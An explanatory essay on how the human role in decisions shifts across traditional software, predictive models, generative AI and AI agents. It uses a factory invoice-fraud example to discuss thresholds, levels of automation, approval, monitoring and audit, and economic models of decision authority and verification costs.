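# How the human role in decisions changes across software, machine learning, generative AI and AI agents

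## Four kinds of system and the decisions people make in each

In most kinds of office work, organisations use computer systems to make decisions or help people make them, such as whether to grant a loan, what to answer a customer or whether to pay a bill. The systems fall into four broad kinds. Traditional software follows rules that programmers wrote in advance. A predictive model turns data about a case into a score, forecast or class, using patterns that machine learning found in past cases. Generative AI produces text, code, images or other content in response to a request. An AI agent is a generative model with tools, such as a web browser or access to a payment system, that chooses and takes a series of steps towards a goal. The four spread in roughly that order, but none replaced the one before, and a single product may contain them all.

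People make decisions with all four kinds of system, but what they decide and when they decide it differ. Some are planning decisions, about what to do, which approach to take and what counts as done. Others are execution decisions, about how to carry out a plan. Researchers have used usage records to measure how people and AI assistants divide the two. Someone also holds decision authority, the right to make the final choice in a case, and someone, not necessarily the same person, has to answer for the outcome.

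### How people tell each system what they want

A system's specification is the form in which people tell it what they want. For traditional software, the specification is the rule itself. The European Union's AI Act does not cover such software. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) explain that an AI system infers from its input how to produce an output, while traditional software runs on "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations". The guidelines count expert systems as AI, such as an early medical program that reasons from knowledge supplied by doctors to draw conclusions about a patient's symptoms. In terms of who decides, however, an expert system has more in common with traditional software, because people set down its rules before it ran.

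A predictive model applies a rule learned from past cases rather than one written by a person. Its builders collect the cases, choose the outcome that the model should predict (the training target), and run a training procedure to find the pattern that links the two. The European Commission's examples include a spam filter that learns from emails people have marked as spam or not spam, and a fraud detector that learns from labelled transactions. Human intent enters through the choice of data and labels, sometimes without anyone noticing. If an accounts department could label only the frauds it discovered, its model learns what those frauds look like. Wissuchek and Zschech (2025) point out in *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems* that such a model does not operate beyond its initial labels and cannot change its own objective. Someone must also set the threshold, which is how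 high the model's score must be before any action follows.

A generative model is also trained, but its first training target has little to do with the tasks users give it. A language model first learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word. Developers then train it further to follow instructions, and a company that builds a product around it usually adds standing instructions. Users, who often had no part in building the system, specify the particular task only when they write a prompt in everyday language.

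People give an agent a goal and permissions that determine which records it may read, whom it may write to and how much it may spend. *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (Gupta and Kumar, 2026) lists four criteria for an agent: it receives a goal rather than a task specification, selects and invokes its own tools, maintains state from one step to the next, and delivers finished work without human intervention along the way. The last criterion is stricter than ordinary usage, since many products called agents stop to ask for human input.

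There is no generally accepted definition of an AI agent. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares how two leading developers define the term. OpenAI's definition, "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", is based on the result, while Anthropic's is based on the model directing the process and controlling how it accomplishes a task. The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* distinguishes AI agents from "agentic AI", a term it reserves for several coordinated agents that split up a task and work on it for longer with little supervision. *Mind the Gap* (2026), which compares eleven regulatory instruments and industry frameworks with the designs of six leading developers, finds that legal definitions consistently conflate what a model can do with the architecture that makes it an agent. Identifying what people still decide requires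 separating the two, because the same model can draft letters in one product and send them by itself in another, depending on the tools and permissions people gave it.

### One invoice, four systems

Suppose a factory orders spare parts for 4,000 euros from a supplier it has used for years. A week after the parts arrive, an invoice comes by email. The amount, order number and supplier's name are correct, but the bank account is new. The supplier may have changed banks, or a fraudster may have copied an old invoice and put in their own account.

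The factory's traditional software pays any invoice that matches its order. A finance manager approved that rule two years ago, and a programmer coded it. This invoice matches, so the software pays it on the due date, and the only thing anyone sees is a line in the list of payments. The manager made one decision for all matching invoices, before this one existed, and did not think about bank accounts. A clerk gets involved only when an invoice doesn't match, and then sees which field differs.

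Now the factory adds a predictive model, which scores every invoice for fraud before payment. Because of the new account, this one gets a fraud probability of 3%, which is above the factory's threshold, so it goes to the clerk. She sees the score and perhaps the features that raised it, and she can pay the invoice, hold it or ask about it. If the system recommends holding the invoice and she pays it anyway, that is an override. She has decision authority only over invoices above the threshold, since the people who chose the threshold decided about the rest.

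To question the supplier using generative AI, the clerk types a short request, changes a sentence in the polite email it drafts, and sends it. The system chose the wording and perhaps which facts to mention, while she decided whether to ask, what to ask, and where to send the question. The last decision probably matters most, because an email to the address on the invoice may go straight to the fraudster. She sees the whole draft before she sends it. Reading it for errors is verification, which means checking whether a system's output or action is what someone wanted.

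An agent gets a broader instruction, such as to clear the invoices on hold, query anything doubtful, and pay the valid ones, up to 5,000 euros, without asking. It looks up earlier payments, finds that the account is new, writes to the supplier, reads the reply and pays. The agent decides which records to consult, which address to write to, and whether the reply is good enough, all of which the clerk used to decide. Depending on how the factory set the agent up, she may now see a request to approve the payment, a running list of steps that she can interrupt, or nothing until someone opens the log at the end of the month.

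### From a probability to a decision

A 3% chance of fraud can be enough to hold an invoice because paying a fraudulent invoice can cost far more than delaying a genuine one. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the general rule, which is to choose the option with the lowest expected cost for each case, calculated from the probability of each outcome given what is known about that case.

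Say that paying a fraudulent invoice costs the factory 4,000 euros, that a review costs 20 euros of a clerk's time, and that a review always catches fraud. Write *p* for the probability that an invoice is fraudulent. Paying without a review costs 4,000 euros if the invoice is fraudulent and nothing otherwise, so its expected cost is 4,000 × *p*. A review costs 20 euros either way. The factory should therefore review whenever

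4,000 × *p* > 20, that is, whenever *p* > 20 / 4,000 = 0.005, or 0.5%.

For the invoice with the new bank account, *p* is 0.03. Paying it unseen has an expected cost of 120 euros, six times the price of a review. (A common shortcut treats every correct decision as free and gives 20 / 4,020, or just under 0.498%. The small gap arises because a review costs 20 euros even when it does find a fraud.)

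Software does not calculate the best threshold unless someone sets it up to. *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning*, part of the documentation for the widely used machine-learning library scikit-learn, says that a classifier with two possible outputs uses a probability threshold of 0.5 by default, which is most likely not optimal for the task at hand. For the factory, this default is a hundred times too high. An invoice with a 40% chance of being fraudulent would go through unreviewed, which would save 20 euros but carry an expected loss of 1,600 euros.

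Suppose 10,000 invoices arrive in a month and ten are fraudulent. Paying them all without review loses 40,000 euros, while reviewing them all costs 200,000. If the model puts 600 invoices above the 0.5% line, including eight of the ten frauds, reviewing only those 600 costs 12,000 euros and the two missed frauds lose another 8,000, for a total of 20,000.

Before the clerk opens her queue, other people have chosen which costs to count and have decided or guessed each number in the calculation. If a review takes twice as long, the threshold doubles to 1%. If the invoice is for 400 euros instead of 4,000, the threshold rises to 5%, so using one threshold for all invoices is a compromise. Probabl's *Cost-sensitive learning to optimize business metrics*, a tutorial on card fraud, treats the whole problem as designing a policy for accepting or rejecting transactions before anyone knows which are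 fraudulent. The calculation above leaves out some costs. A genuine supplier who is paid two weeks late may be annoyed enough to matter, and a manager who omits that cost has in effect set it at zero. The calculation also depends on the model's probabilities being right, meaning that about three in every hundred invoices with a score of 3% turn out to be fraudulent.

### Four stages of a decision

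Engineers who study how people work with machines had terms for these divisions of labour well before generative AI. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides what a system can take over into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and implementing the action. A system can automate each function to a different degree, from fully manual to fully automatic. The model is meant to help designers decide what to automate and how far. They should first consider how a choice would affect the performance of the people involved, then how reliable the automation is and how serious the consequences of a bad decision or action would be. The paper advises caution because automation changes people's work rather than simply removing it, and can require new coordination from them.

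The factory's four systems fall on the stages as follows.

| | Gathering information | Analysing it | Choosing | Acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional software | Reads the invoice and the order | Compares the fields | Applies a choice that the manager made in advance | Pays |
| Predictive model | Takes in the data fields that its builders selected | Estimates the probability of fraud | The threshold sorts the invoices; the clerk chooses for those above it | The clerk or the payment software pays |
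| Generative AI | The clerk supplies the facts | Can summarise them if she asks | The clerk chooses | Drafts the email; the clerk sends it |
| AI agent | Searches the records and asks the supplier | Assesses the reply | Picks each next step and, within its limit, whether to pay | Writes to the supplier and pays |

Generative AI does not fit neatly into the scheme. A draft email goes beyond analysis because most of the action is already done, but it has no effect until someone sends it. Agents are also hard to place because they go through the stages repeatedly. Writing to the supplier is an action, and the supplier's reply is new information. A person who approves only the final payment therefore steps in after the agent has made many smaller choices and taken other actions, including sending an email that the supplier has already received.

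### The argument over levels of automation

The stages refined an older, simpler idea, a single scale from human control to full automation. In 1978 Sheridan and Verplank published a ten-level scale of this kind for the remote operation of undersea equipment. Cars have a similar scale, with six levels from no automation to full autonomy.

Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, objects that a single scale makes every gain in automation look like a loss of human control. He treats automation and control as separate dimensions. A surgical robot is highly automated and gives the surgeon finer control over incisions in hard-to-reach places. An airbag or a pacemaker is also highly automated but leaves no room for control, because nobody has time to intervene. Playing the piano involves a great deal of control and hardly any automation, which people enjoy. In an accounts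 department, a clerk who can set a limit for each supplier, look through tomorrow's payments and cancel one has more control over payments, even though the process is largely automatic, than a clerk who types them in one by one from a manager's list.

In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning question the evidence that designers can use levels to predict how well people will perform, how heavy their workload will be and how much they will know about what is going on. A 2014 meta-analysis of 18 studies had found such patterns, but only four of the studies had participants other than students. Jamieson and Skraaning took those four and added their own experiment with licensed nuclear power plant operators in a full simulator. They then correlated the degree of automation with how well people did their main task in routine operation. On a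 scale from −1 to 1, the correlation was zero in three of the five studies, −0.816 in one and 1 in the study of airline pilots. Five studies are few, and they themselves doubt the ranking method behind the figures, but it is hard to derive a design rule from results that vary this much.

Jamieson and Skraaning also report that several airlines began with a policy that defined levels of cockpit automation as a strict hierarchy. The airlines dropped it after some experience, because pilots can switch the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other features on and off independently, so the combinations have no strict order. Jamieson and Skraaning concede that the pooled results support predictions for simple work settings, and that levels are an intuitive way to describe automation.

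Defenders of levels have addressed that last point, among others. Wickens (2017) argues in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After* that both simpler and more elaborate versions of the model can meet some of the concerns about its use in design. *From Here to Autonomy*, a review of decades of automation research, keeps levels among the central choices designers make about how people and autonomous systems interact. Sheridan takes a more modest position. According to Canellas and Haga (2020), he explained in 2018 that levels were never meant as "a prescription for designing automation", and cited the US government's categories for automated vehicles as an example of levels that do not suit their context.

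For AI agents, the most useful version so far may be *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), which defines five levels by the user's role. It defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without the user's involvement, and treats it as a choice developers make, separate from what the agent is capable of. To show this, the paper keeps the model, the tools and the user's request the same and varies only the role. In the factory, a clerk who is an operator plans the work herself and calls on the agent for help. As a collaborator, she shares the planning and the work with the agent and can take over at any time. As a consultant, she lets the agent lead and answers its questions, such as whether the supplier has mentioned a new bank. As an approver, she is contacted only in risky situations that someone has specified in advance, such as a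 payment above the limit. As an observer, she can watch. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting a company's own agents by risk, adopts these five levels and calls for stricter governance at higher levels.

The criticism does not seem to apply to this use of levels, because it describes an arrangement and makes no forecast. A risk officer who knows that the clerk is an approver knows when she comes in, but not whether she will catch a fraud. A single label can also hide differences between tasks. An agent may read records freely, ask before it writes to a supplier, and have no access to payments. Feng and colleagues partly address this by separating autonomy from agency, which they define as the capacity to form an intention and act on it. Agency depends on the tools an agent has, so an agent with only a calculator can run unsupervised all day, with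 high autonomy and little agency. The factory can likewise restrain its agent either by withholding the payment tool or by requiring approval for each use.

### What people settle before the system runs

People have not steadily left the process from one kind of system to the next. The factory's matching rule, the oldest of the four systems, paid invoices with nobody in the room, and a predictive model with a threshold can refuse a card payment with nobody present. When people use generative AI for drafts, a person writes the prompt and reads the result. An agent may then work alone for an hour, or stop every two minutes to ask. *Generative to Agentic AI* (Schneider, 2025) has a table that gives classical machine learning no autonomy, generative AI "assistive autonomy", and agents anything from partial to full autonomy. This is a reasonable ranking of how broad a task each can take on from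 a short instruction, but it does not show how far people are present.

The four kinds of system differ in how much people settle before the system runs and how much is left open until it runs. The European Commission draws a similar line between a system's "building phase" and its "use phase". With the matching rule, everything but the input is fixed beforehand, so a programmer can say exactly what the software will do with any invoice. With the predictive model, people fix the data, the target and the threshold, and training fixes the pattern before the first live invoice arrives. At this point people no longer know the rule, because they chose the examples and not the pattern. A generative model leaves the content of each answer open until someone asks. An agent also leaves open the steps and a good part of the planning.

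People leave these things open because they cannot settle them all in advance. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, an economic analysis of agents that act for consumers and firms, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues note that the person giving instructions cannot specify every unusual case the agent might meet. The person may be unable to state their preferences fully or consistently, or the agent may misinterpret what they did state. These problems are worse for some tasks than for others. Someone selling a house mostly cares about price and speed, while a buyer cares about the commute, the schools, the layout, the age of the roof and much more, so small errors in conveying those preferences can add up. Paying an invoice is usually simpler, but a change of bank account can complicate it.

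Schneider observes both that an agent can work from less detailed instructions and that it can be harder to specify well. The written rule failed on the new bank account because its author had not thought of bank accounts. An agent might handle the change sensibly even though nobody mentioned it, but it might also accept a reassuring reply from the fraudster, which nobody will have ruled out.

### Approval, monitoring and audit

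Oversight means monitoring a system with the ability to approve, correct or stop it, though the word also has separate legal meanings. It can happen at different times. In the factory, for example, a person can approve a payment before it is made, watch payments while the agent works, or examine them afterwards.

With approval, nothing happens until a person says yes. Engineers often call this having a human in the loop. The clerk keeps decision authority over each payment, but reviewing them takes her time and causes some delay. How useful her approval is depends on what the request shows her. She has no reason to refuse one that reads "Pay 4,000 euros to this supplier?", but she has something to check if it shows the new account number beside the old one, and the address that the agent wrote to. Approval can also be weakened by automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output without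 enough checking. People can approve rules as well as individual cases. The finance manager did this with the matching rule, and she does it again when she lets the agent pay up to 5,000 euros on its own.

Monitoring, often called having a human on the loop, lets the system go ahead unless someone steps in. It requires enough time between the first sign of trouble and the harm, and a person who is still paying attention. *From Here to Autonomy* argues that the more autonomous and reliable a system becomes, the less aware its operators are of the situation and the less likely they are to be able to take over when they must. For example, a clerk who has watched the agent pay 3,000 invoices correctly is poorly prepared to catch and stop a wrong payment.

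An audit happens after the event, so it can prevent harm only in later cases, though it can sometimes undo the harm already done. Shneiderman's example is sudden crashes on stock and currency markets, in which high-speed trading programs have caused losses of billions of dollars within minutes. With adequate logs of the trades, market managers can often repair the damage. For airbags and pacemakers, which act too fast for a person to approve or monitor each action, he relies on careful design, extensive testing before use, and monitoring many devices over time to improve them. A bank transfer to a fraudster falls between these cases. The factory may get its money back if someone spots the payment the same afternoon, but the chance is much lower if the auditor finds it at the end of the quarter.

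An auditor also needs different evidence for each system. For the matching rule, the code and the invoice are enough to explain why the payment went out. For the predictive model, she needs the score, the threshold in force that day and the clerk's decision. For the agent, she needs a record of every step: which files it opened, where it sent its question, what came back, and which permission covered the payment. If the factory did not keep that record from the start, she will not be able to tell how a payment of 4,000 euros came about.

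## Economic models of who should decide and how much to check

Approving, monitoring and auditing take people's time, and the factory has to choose how much time to spend and on which payments. Economists model such choices by assuming what people and machines can do, what each costs and what everyone involved wants, then working out which arrangement does best. These assumptions may not hold in a particular office, and there is little data yet on whether they hold for the newest systems.

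### Work that someone could write down as rules

Traditional software took over some office tasks early but did not take over others for decades. *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (Autor, Levy and Murnane, 2003) explains this pattern by whether a task is routine, meaning that a machine can do it by following explicit programmed rules. Much of bookkeeping is routine in this sense, though it takes a person training and care. To explain why other tasks were not routine, the paper quotes the philosopher Michael Polanyi: "We can know more than we can tell." In 2003, most adults could drive through city traffic or read the handwriting on a cheque, but nobody could say exactly how people do these things, so programmers could not write rules for them.

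In their model, a firm needs both routine and non-routine work, and computers can replace people only in the routine part. Write R for the routine work that people do, C for the routine work that computers do, N for non-routine work, and s for a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much non-routine work matters. Output is then

(R + C)^(1 − s) × N^s.

Because routine labor (R) and computers (C) add together, an employer will not pay a person more for routine work than a computer costs for the same amount. When computers get cheaper, pay for routine work falls with their price. Firms then use more routine work, which makes each hour of non-routine work more productive, and people who can do both move to non-routine work.

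Autor and colleagues tested this on descriptions of what each US occupation involves, combined with census and labour force data from 1960 to 1998. From the 1970s on, people did less routine work and more non-routine analysis and communication, and the shift was concentrated in industries that were computerising fast. It was small in the 1960s, before most offices had computers. It occurred at every level of education, and much of it happened within occupations, so a bookkeeper in 1998 could have the same job title as one in 1960 but do different tasks. The study was observational; the ideal test, they say, would compare two identical closed economies, only one of which got cheap computers. They did check two rival explanations, rising education and women's growing attachment to paid work, and found the same shifts within education and gender groups as between them.

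The factory's matching rule fits this account well. It leaves mismatches to the clerk, and Autor and colleagues expected people to do more tasks like "responding to discrepancies". Machine learning then overcame the limit they described, since a model can learn to read handwriting without anyone explaining how reading works. The tasks that machine learning leaves to people therefore need a different explanation.

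### Prediction and judgment

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2018), in *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, divide a decision into prediction and judgment. Prediction is using information one has to produce information one doesn't have, and judgment is working out what each possible outcome would be worth. In the factory's fraud check, the model's 3% is a prediction, while the costs behind the threshold come from judgment. Agrawal and colleagues use "judgment" more strictly, only for cases where the manager can't write such costs down beforehand. For instance, the value of keeping an old supplier happy might depend on things she notices only when the case is in front of her.

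Agrawal and colleagues show that cheaper prediction makes judgment more valuable in some cases but not in others. Suppose the factory's buyer can stay with the old supplier, which is worth 10,000 euros a year, or switch to a newcomer, which is worth 16,000 if the newcomer proves dependable and nothing if not. The chances are even, so switching is worth 8,000 on average and she stays. Now suppose she discovers something that no data set contains, either a hidden advantage that adds 8,000 euros to the good outcome or a hidden drawback that takes 8,000 off it.

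Without a prediction, knowing about the advantage changes her decision, because the average of 24,000 and nothing is 12,000, which beats 10,000. Knowing about the drawback changes nothing, because she would have stayed anyway. Now suppose she has a model that can predict that the newcomer is dependable. She will switch for 16,000 whether or not she knows about the advantage. The drawback, however, would cut the value to 8,000, so knowing about it makes her stay. In this example, better prediction makes spotting hidden drawbacks more valuable and spotting hidden advantages less so. In an accounts department with a good fraud model, this would mean that people are useful mainly for spotting problems with payments that look fine.

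People cannot study every case, though. Agrawal and colleagues distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, which lies with whoever or whatever actually decides. In their model, a person who watches more kinds of case gets worse at judging each one. She does best to concentrate on the kinds where her judgment matters most and let the machine's prediction decide the rest, including some she would have decided better had she looked. If the cases where judgment matters most become more common, she should attend to fewer kinds and leave more to the machine. So a clerk can keep the right to decide on every invoice and sensibly not use it for most of them. An observer would find it hard to tell this from automation bias, since in both situations the clerk accepts the output without checking it.

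The boundary between prediction and judgment also moves. When a clerk holds a payment because of a cost the model did not include, her decision becomes data, and with enough of these decisions a model can learn to predict hers. Agrawal and colleagues note that this has limits, because some events are too rare to learn from, privacy makes some data unavailable, and workers who expect a system to replace them have a reason to train it badly. In 2018 they could still treat judgment as something no machine could do, but agents have made that distinction less clear. An agent that accepts a supplier's reply and pays has in effect weighed the risk of fraud against the cost of delay, though nobody gave it a figure for either, and the factory might have weighed them differently.

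### Who should have the last word

In *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020) argue that an employer might let a person decide even when a machine chooses better, because people try harder to find things out when the decision is theirs.

Suppose an employer is choosing among several projects. The employer's best project is worth B to the employer. The employee has a different favourite, which is worth only αB to the employer. The employee gets b from her own favourite and βb from the employer's. Both α and β lie between 0 and 1, and the closer they are to 1, the more the two agree. Other projects are so bad that picking a project blindly is worse than doing nothing, which is worth 0 to both.

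At first nobody knows which project is which. The employee finds out with probability e, which depends on her effort, and the cost of that effort, g(e), rises at an increasing rate. The AI finds out with probability E, its reliability, at no extra cost, and then picks the employer's favourite. Whichever of the two lacks authority reports its findings to the other. There are four possible situations.

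| Who has found out | Employer's payoff if the person decides | Employer's payoff if the AI decides |
|---|---|---|
| Both | αB | B |
| Only the person | αB | αB |
| Only the AI | B | B |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

Authority matters directly only in the first row. Weighting each row by its probability gives the employer's expected payoff:

person decides: eαB + (1 − e)EB

AI decides: EB + (1 − E)eαB.

The employee weighs up her own payoff in the same way and subtracts the cost of her effort:

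person decides: eb + (1 − e)Eβb − g(e)

AI decides: Eβb + (1 − E)eb − g(e).

She raises her effort until a little more would cost as much as it brings in. If she decides, finding out gains her b, but she gives up the βb that she would have received with probability E from the AI's suggestion. If the AI decides, finding out gains her b only when the AI has found nothing, which happens with probability 1 − E. Writing g′(e) for the cost of a little more effort, the two conditions are

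person decides: g′(e) = (1 − Eβ)b

AI decides: g′(e) = (1 − E)b.

Since β is at most 1, the first right-hand side is never smaller than the second, so she tries at least as hard when she decides as when the AI does. When the AI decides, most of her research is wasted, and she may "fall asleep at the wheel", as Athey and colleagues put it. In both cases, her effort falls as the AI gets more reliable.

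The choice can be close. Suppose the cost of effort is e²/2, so that g′(e) = e, and let b = 1, B = 100, α = 0.8 and β = 0.5. The employee's effort is then 1 − 0.5E if she decides and 1 − E if the AI does. If the AI finds the answer 60% of the time (E = 0.6), her effort is 0.7 under her own authority, and the employer gets 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 60 = 74. Under AI authority her effort is 0.4, and the employer gets 60 + 0.4 × 0.4 × 80 = 72.8, so the employee should decide. If the AI finds the answer 70% of the time, the AI should decide.

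| AI reliability (E) | Her effort if she decides | Employer gets | Her effort if the AI decides | Employer gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1 | 80 | – | – |
| 0.6 | 0.7 | 74 | 0.4 | 72.8 |
| 0.7 | 0.65 | 76.5 | 0.3 | 77.2 |
| 0.9 | 0.55 | 84.5 | 0.1 | 90.8 |

When the AI finds out in 60% of cases, both it and the person have found out in 42%, and in each of these her choice leaves the employer 20 worse off, an average loss of 8.4. Her additional effort of 0.3 helps in the 40% of cases where the AI has found nothing, and each success is worth 80, an average gain of 9.6. Human authority therefore leaves the employer better off by 1.2. If her effort were the same whoever decided, AI authority would always be better for the employer, so the argument for leaving the person in charge depends entirely on her working harder when she has authority.

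The oddest result in the table is the first row, where an employer with no AI gets 80, more than with an AI that is right 60% or 70% of the time. The employer gains from the AI only when it is right more than 75% of the time. This is because effort is only a small burden to the employee in this example, so without an AI to fall back on, she finds the answer every time. If she cares half as much about the outcome (b = 0.5), the employer gets 40 without the AI and 67 with one that is right 60% of the time.

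The working paper also gives a shortcut formula for one family of effort costs, but the formula inverts the ratio of the two efforts and would give the AI authority at 60% as well as at 70%. The payoffs and effort conditions above do not depend on this formula. The abstract of the version that Athey and colleagues published in *AEA Papers and Proceedings* gives the same conclusions as the working paper: an employer that needs the person's effort is more likely to let her decide, to spend less on making the AI reliable, and to adopt an AI that may be biased.

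These conclusions lead to four types of AI. A "replacement AI" decides by itself, while an "augmentation AI" advises a person who decides, and the employer wants both to be as good as possible. An "unreliable AI" also decides, but the employer keeps it below its technical best so that people stay alert. An "antagonistic AI" advises a person who decides, but leans towards options she dislikes so that she works harder to have an alternative ready. Miller (2020), reporting on the work for Stanford's business school, describes Athey's example of managers who like to hire people who resemble them. An unbiased AI would annoy these managers into reading every application, but they might then use their authority to hire the same people as before. The last two types are hard to recommend outside the model, because the model includes only the employer's and the employee's payoffs and omits the harm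 to customers or applicants from a system deliberately made worse.

The basic version also assumes the AI's objective matches the employer's. Athey and colleagues relax this assumption by letting the AI sometimes pick a worse project. If, at 70% reliability, one in ten of its picks is worth half as much to the employer but the same to the employee, AI authority yields 73.7 and human authority about 75.3, so the person should decide after all.

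### Checking once at the end

The models so far involve a single decision. Generative AI and agents often carry out several steps in a row, so somebody has to choose where in the sequence to check. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) represents work as a fixed series of steps, all of which must succeed. A person can do a step by hand, or let AI try it, then check the output and have the AI try again if it is wrong.

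If the AI succeeds at a step with probability q, it needs 1/q attempts on average. If each attempt takes time t to check, the expected checking time is t/q. A step that succeeds half the time and takes ten minutes to check needs 20 minutes of checking on average. The AI can also run several steps in a row while the person checks only the last output, which Demirer and colleagues call a chain. All the steps must succeed in the same attempt, so the expected checking time is the time for the final check divided by the product of the steps' success probabilities.

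Their main example has three steps. The times have no unit in the paper and are minutes here.

| Step | By hand | One check of the AI's output | AI success rate | Expected time with AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 25 | 25 | 95% | 26.3 |
| Second | 6 | 3.5 | 30% | 11.7 |
| Third | 8 | 4 | 90% | 4.4 |

If each step is assigned separately, the person should do the first two and the AI the third, which takes 25 + 6 + 4.4 = 35.4 minutes. If the AI runs all three and the person checks only the end result, the total is 4 / (0.95 × 0.3 × 0.9) = 15.6 minutes. The fastest arrangement gives the second step to the AI, even though the AI fails at it more than two times out of three and a person does it in half the time.

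The reason is the neighbouring first step, which is slow for a person to do and equally slow to check, but which the AI almost always gets right. Letting the AI do it unchecked saves 25 minutes, but only if the AI continues through the second step to a point where checking is quick. Doing the first step by hand and chaining only the second and third would take 39.8 minutes, which is longer than using no chain. Someone who assigns each step separately to whichever of person or machine does it better will therefore miss the fastest way to organise the job.

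These results assume that the person recognises every wrong output in four minutes, wherever in the chain the error arose. The chain succeeds in about 26% of attempts, so she sees an average of nearly three wrong outputs before a right one. If each check took a little over nine minutes, the chain would have no advantage over the 35.4-minute arrangement. Imperfect checking does more damage than slow checking. If she let one wrong output in ten through, about 1% of the outputs she accepted from the third step alone would be wrong, compared with 22% for the whole chain, because the chain gives her many more wrong outputs to check. In the factory, the last step might produce a payment note that is quick to read and looks the same whether the agent confirmed the new account with the supplier or with the fraudster.

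Demirer and colleagues also conclude that the order of steps matters as well as their number. In another of their examples, two of four steps suit AI fairly well and two do not. If the two kinds alternate, the fastest plan is to do all four by hand, which takes 28 minutes. If the two suitable steps are next to each other, the AI can chain them, and the total falls to about 24 minutes. People's work may also change in jumps, even as AI improves gradually. The best arrangement can stay the same for long stretches, until a longer chain becomes worthwhile and several steps pass to the AI at once. The model does not determine whether people then end up with broader or narrower jobs.

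They tested the model on two collections of work steps. One is O\*NET, the standard US database of occupations, with roughly 18,000 tasks. The other is a catalogue of business processes, with 13,482 steps in 525 groups. To identify what people already do with AI, they used Anthropic records that match conversations with its chatbot Claude to O\*NET tasks. O\*NET does not give the order of tasks, so they had a language model, GPT-5-mini, put each occupation's tasks into the most plausible sequence. In the business catalogue, practitioners had already recorded the order.

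Steps done with AI tended to cluster. The average unbroken run was 1.45 steps in the occupations and 1.16 in the business processes. Both runs were short, but longer than in 1,000 random reshufflings. In the occupations, a task was 11 percentage points more likely to be done with AI if the task just before or after it was. The difference fell to between 4 and 6 points in comparisons within similar occupations or similar kinds of task. Tasks two places away made no clear difference in these comparisons. The catalogue of business processes had too few comparable steps for this test.

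The results on scattering differ. In the business processes, AI did a smaller share of the steps when the suitable ones were further apart, even with the same share of suitable steps. In the occupations, Demirer and colleagues found no effect distinguishable from zero. They think the results differ because the order of steps was recorded for the business processes but generated for the occupations, and a recorded order is more accurate. This is plausible, but the business data have their own weakness. AI use was labelled by matching each step to the O\*NET task with the most similar wording, and only 4% of the steps then counted as done with AI, against 13% in the occupations.

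Another doubt is that the language model that generated the task order may have put similar tasks next to each other, and people may use AI for both simply because they are similar. Demirer and colleagues tested the method with ten different prompts and against sequences whose true order they knew, and it held up fairly well. This problem cannot explain the clustering in the business catalogue. They call their results associations, not causal effects. A chain is defined by skipped checks, and the data also do not show whether anyone skipped one. People in an occupation may use Claude for two neighbouring tasks without any one person running both in a single request and checking only the final result.

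### When checking costs more than doing

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, apply the problem of checking to the whole economy. (AGI is short for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of what people can.) They give each task two costs. The cost to automate falls as computing power and stored knowledge grow. The cost to verify is

wage of the checker × feedback time ÷ the checker's experience.

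Feedback time is how long it takes to find out the true outcome, from milliseconds for an error in a program's code to years for an investment in a new company. Long waits make checking expensive in this formula, even if the reading takes an hour, because the checker remains responsible for the result until the outcome is known. Experience shortens the process because an expert can often foresee the outcome. However, if experts' pay rises faster than their experience, hiring a more experienced one makes the check more expensive.

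A task is cheap to automate if an agent costs less than a person's wage, and affordable to check if verification costs less than the firm will spend on it. Combining these two conditions gives four zones, shown here with possible examples from the factory.

| | Affordable to check | Too costly to check |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Safe industrial zone: matching invoices with orders | Runaway risk zone: forecasting which suppliers will still be sound in five years |
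| **Costly to automate** | Human artisan zone: repairing an old machine, which then runs or does not | Pure tacit zone: deciding whom to trust as a business partner |

Catalini and colleagues are most concerned about the runaway risk zone. An agent can write a convincing five-year forecast at almost no cost, and a firm that acts on it saves money now, while the losses come later and may fall partly on others. They measure the danger by the share of tasks agents can do cheaply minus the share people can afford to check. Suppose that out of 100 tasks, agents can do 70 cheaply and people can afford to check 50, but only 40 tasks are in both groups. The gap is 20, but agents can cheaply do 30 tasks that nobody can afford to check. Catalini and colleagues acknowledge this difference and say that the second number drives the risk.

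They also expect people to get worse at checking. In the model, experience comes from doing measurable work or from deliberate practice, and it fades over time. If agents take over junior clerks' work, fewer people become senior clerks who can tell an unusual invoice from a fraudulent one. As evidence, they cite a study by Brynjolfsson and co-authors, which found a 16% relative fall in employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI. This is consistent with their prediction, but it doesn't measure anyone's ability to check. The model also leaves out what people learn from checking. If reviewing an agent's payments teaches a clerk even half as much as making them, the decline would be slower.

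The larger claim is that machines cannot take over verification to the same degree as the work itself. This is partly true by definition, because Catalini and colleagues count a check as verification only until someone makes it measurable. Once a program can do the check, as with automated software tests, they reclassify it as execution. Suppose the factory's bank starts automatically comparing the name on every new account with the name on the invoice, which the clerk used to check by telephone. In everyday terms, the factory has automated a check. In the model, the verification left to people is as hard to automate as before, because the part that was easy to automate no longer counts as verification.

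Catalini and colleagues accept that in some fields checking work takes far less effort than doing it, and give mathematical proofs as an example. A proof-checking program can confirm every step of a long proof that no person has read, so people only need to check that the stated theorem is the one they wanted. Software tests also reduce the checking left to people, but by less, because a program can pass every test and still do something that nobody thought to test.

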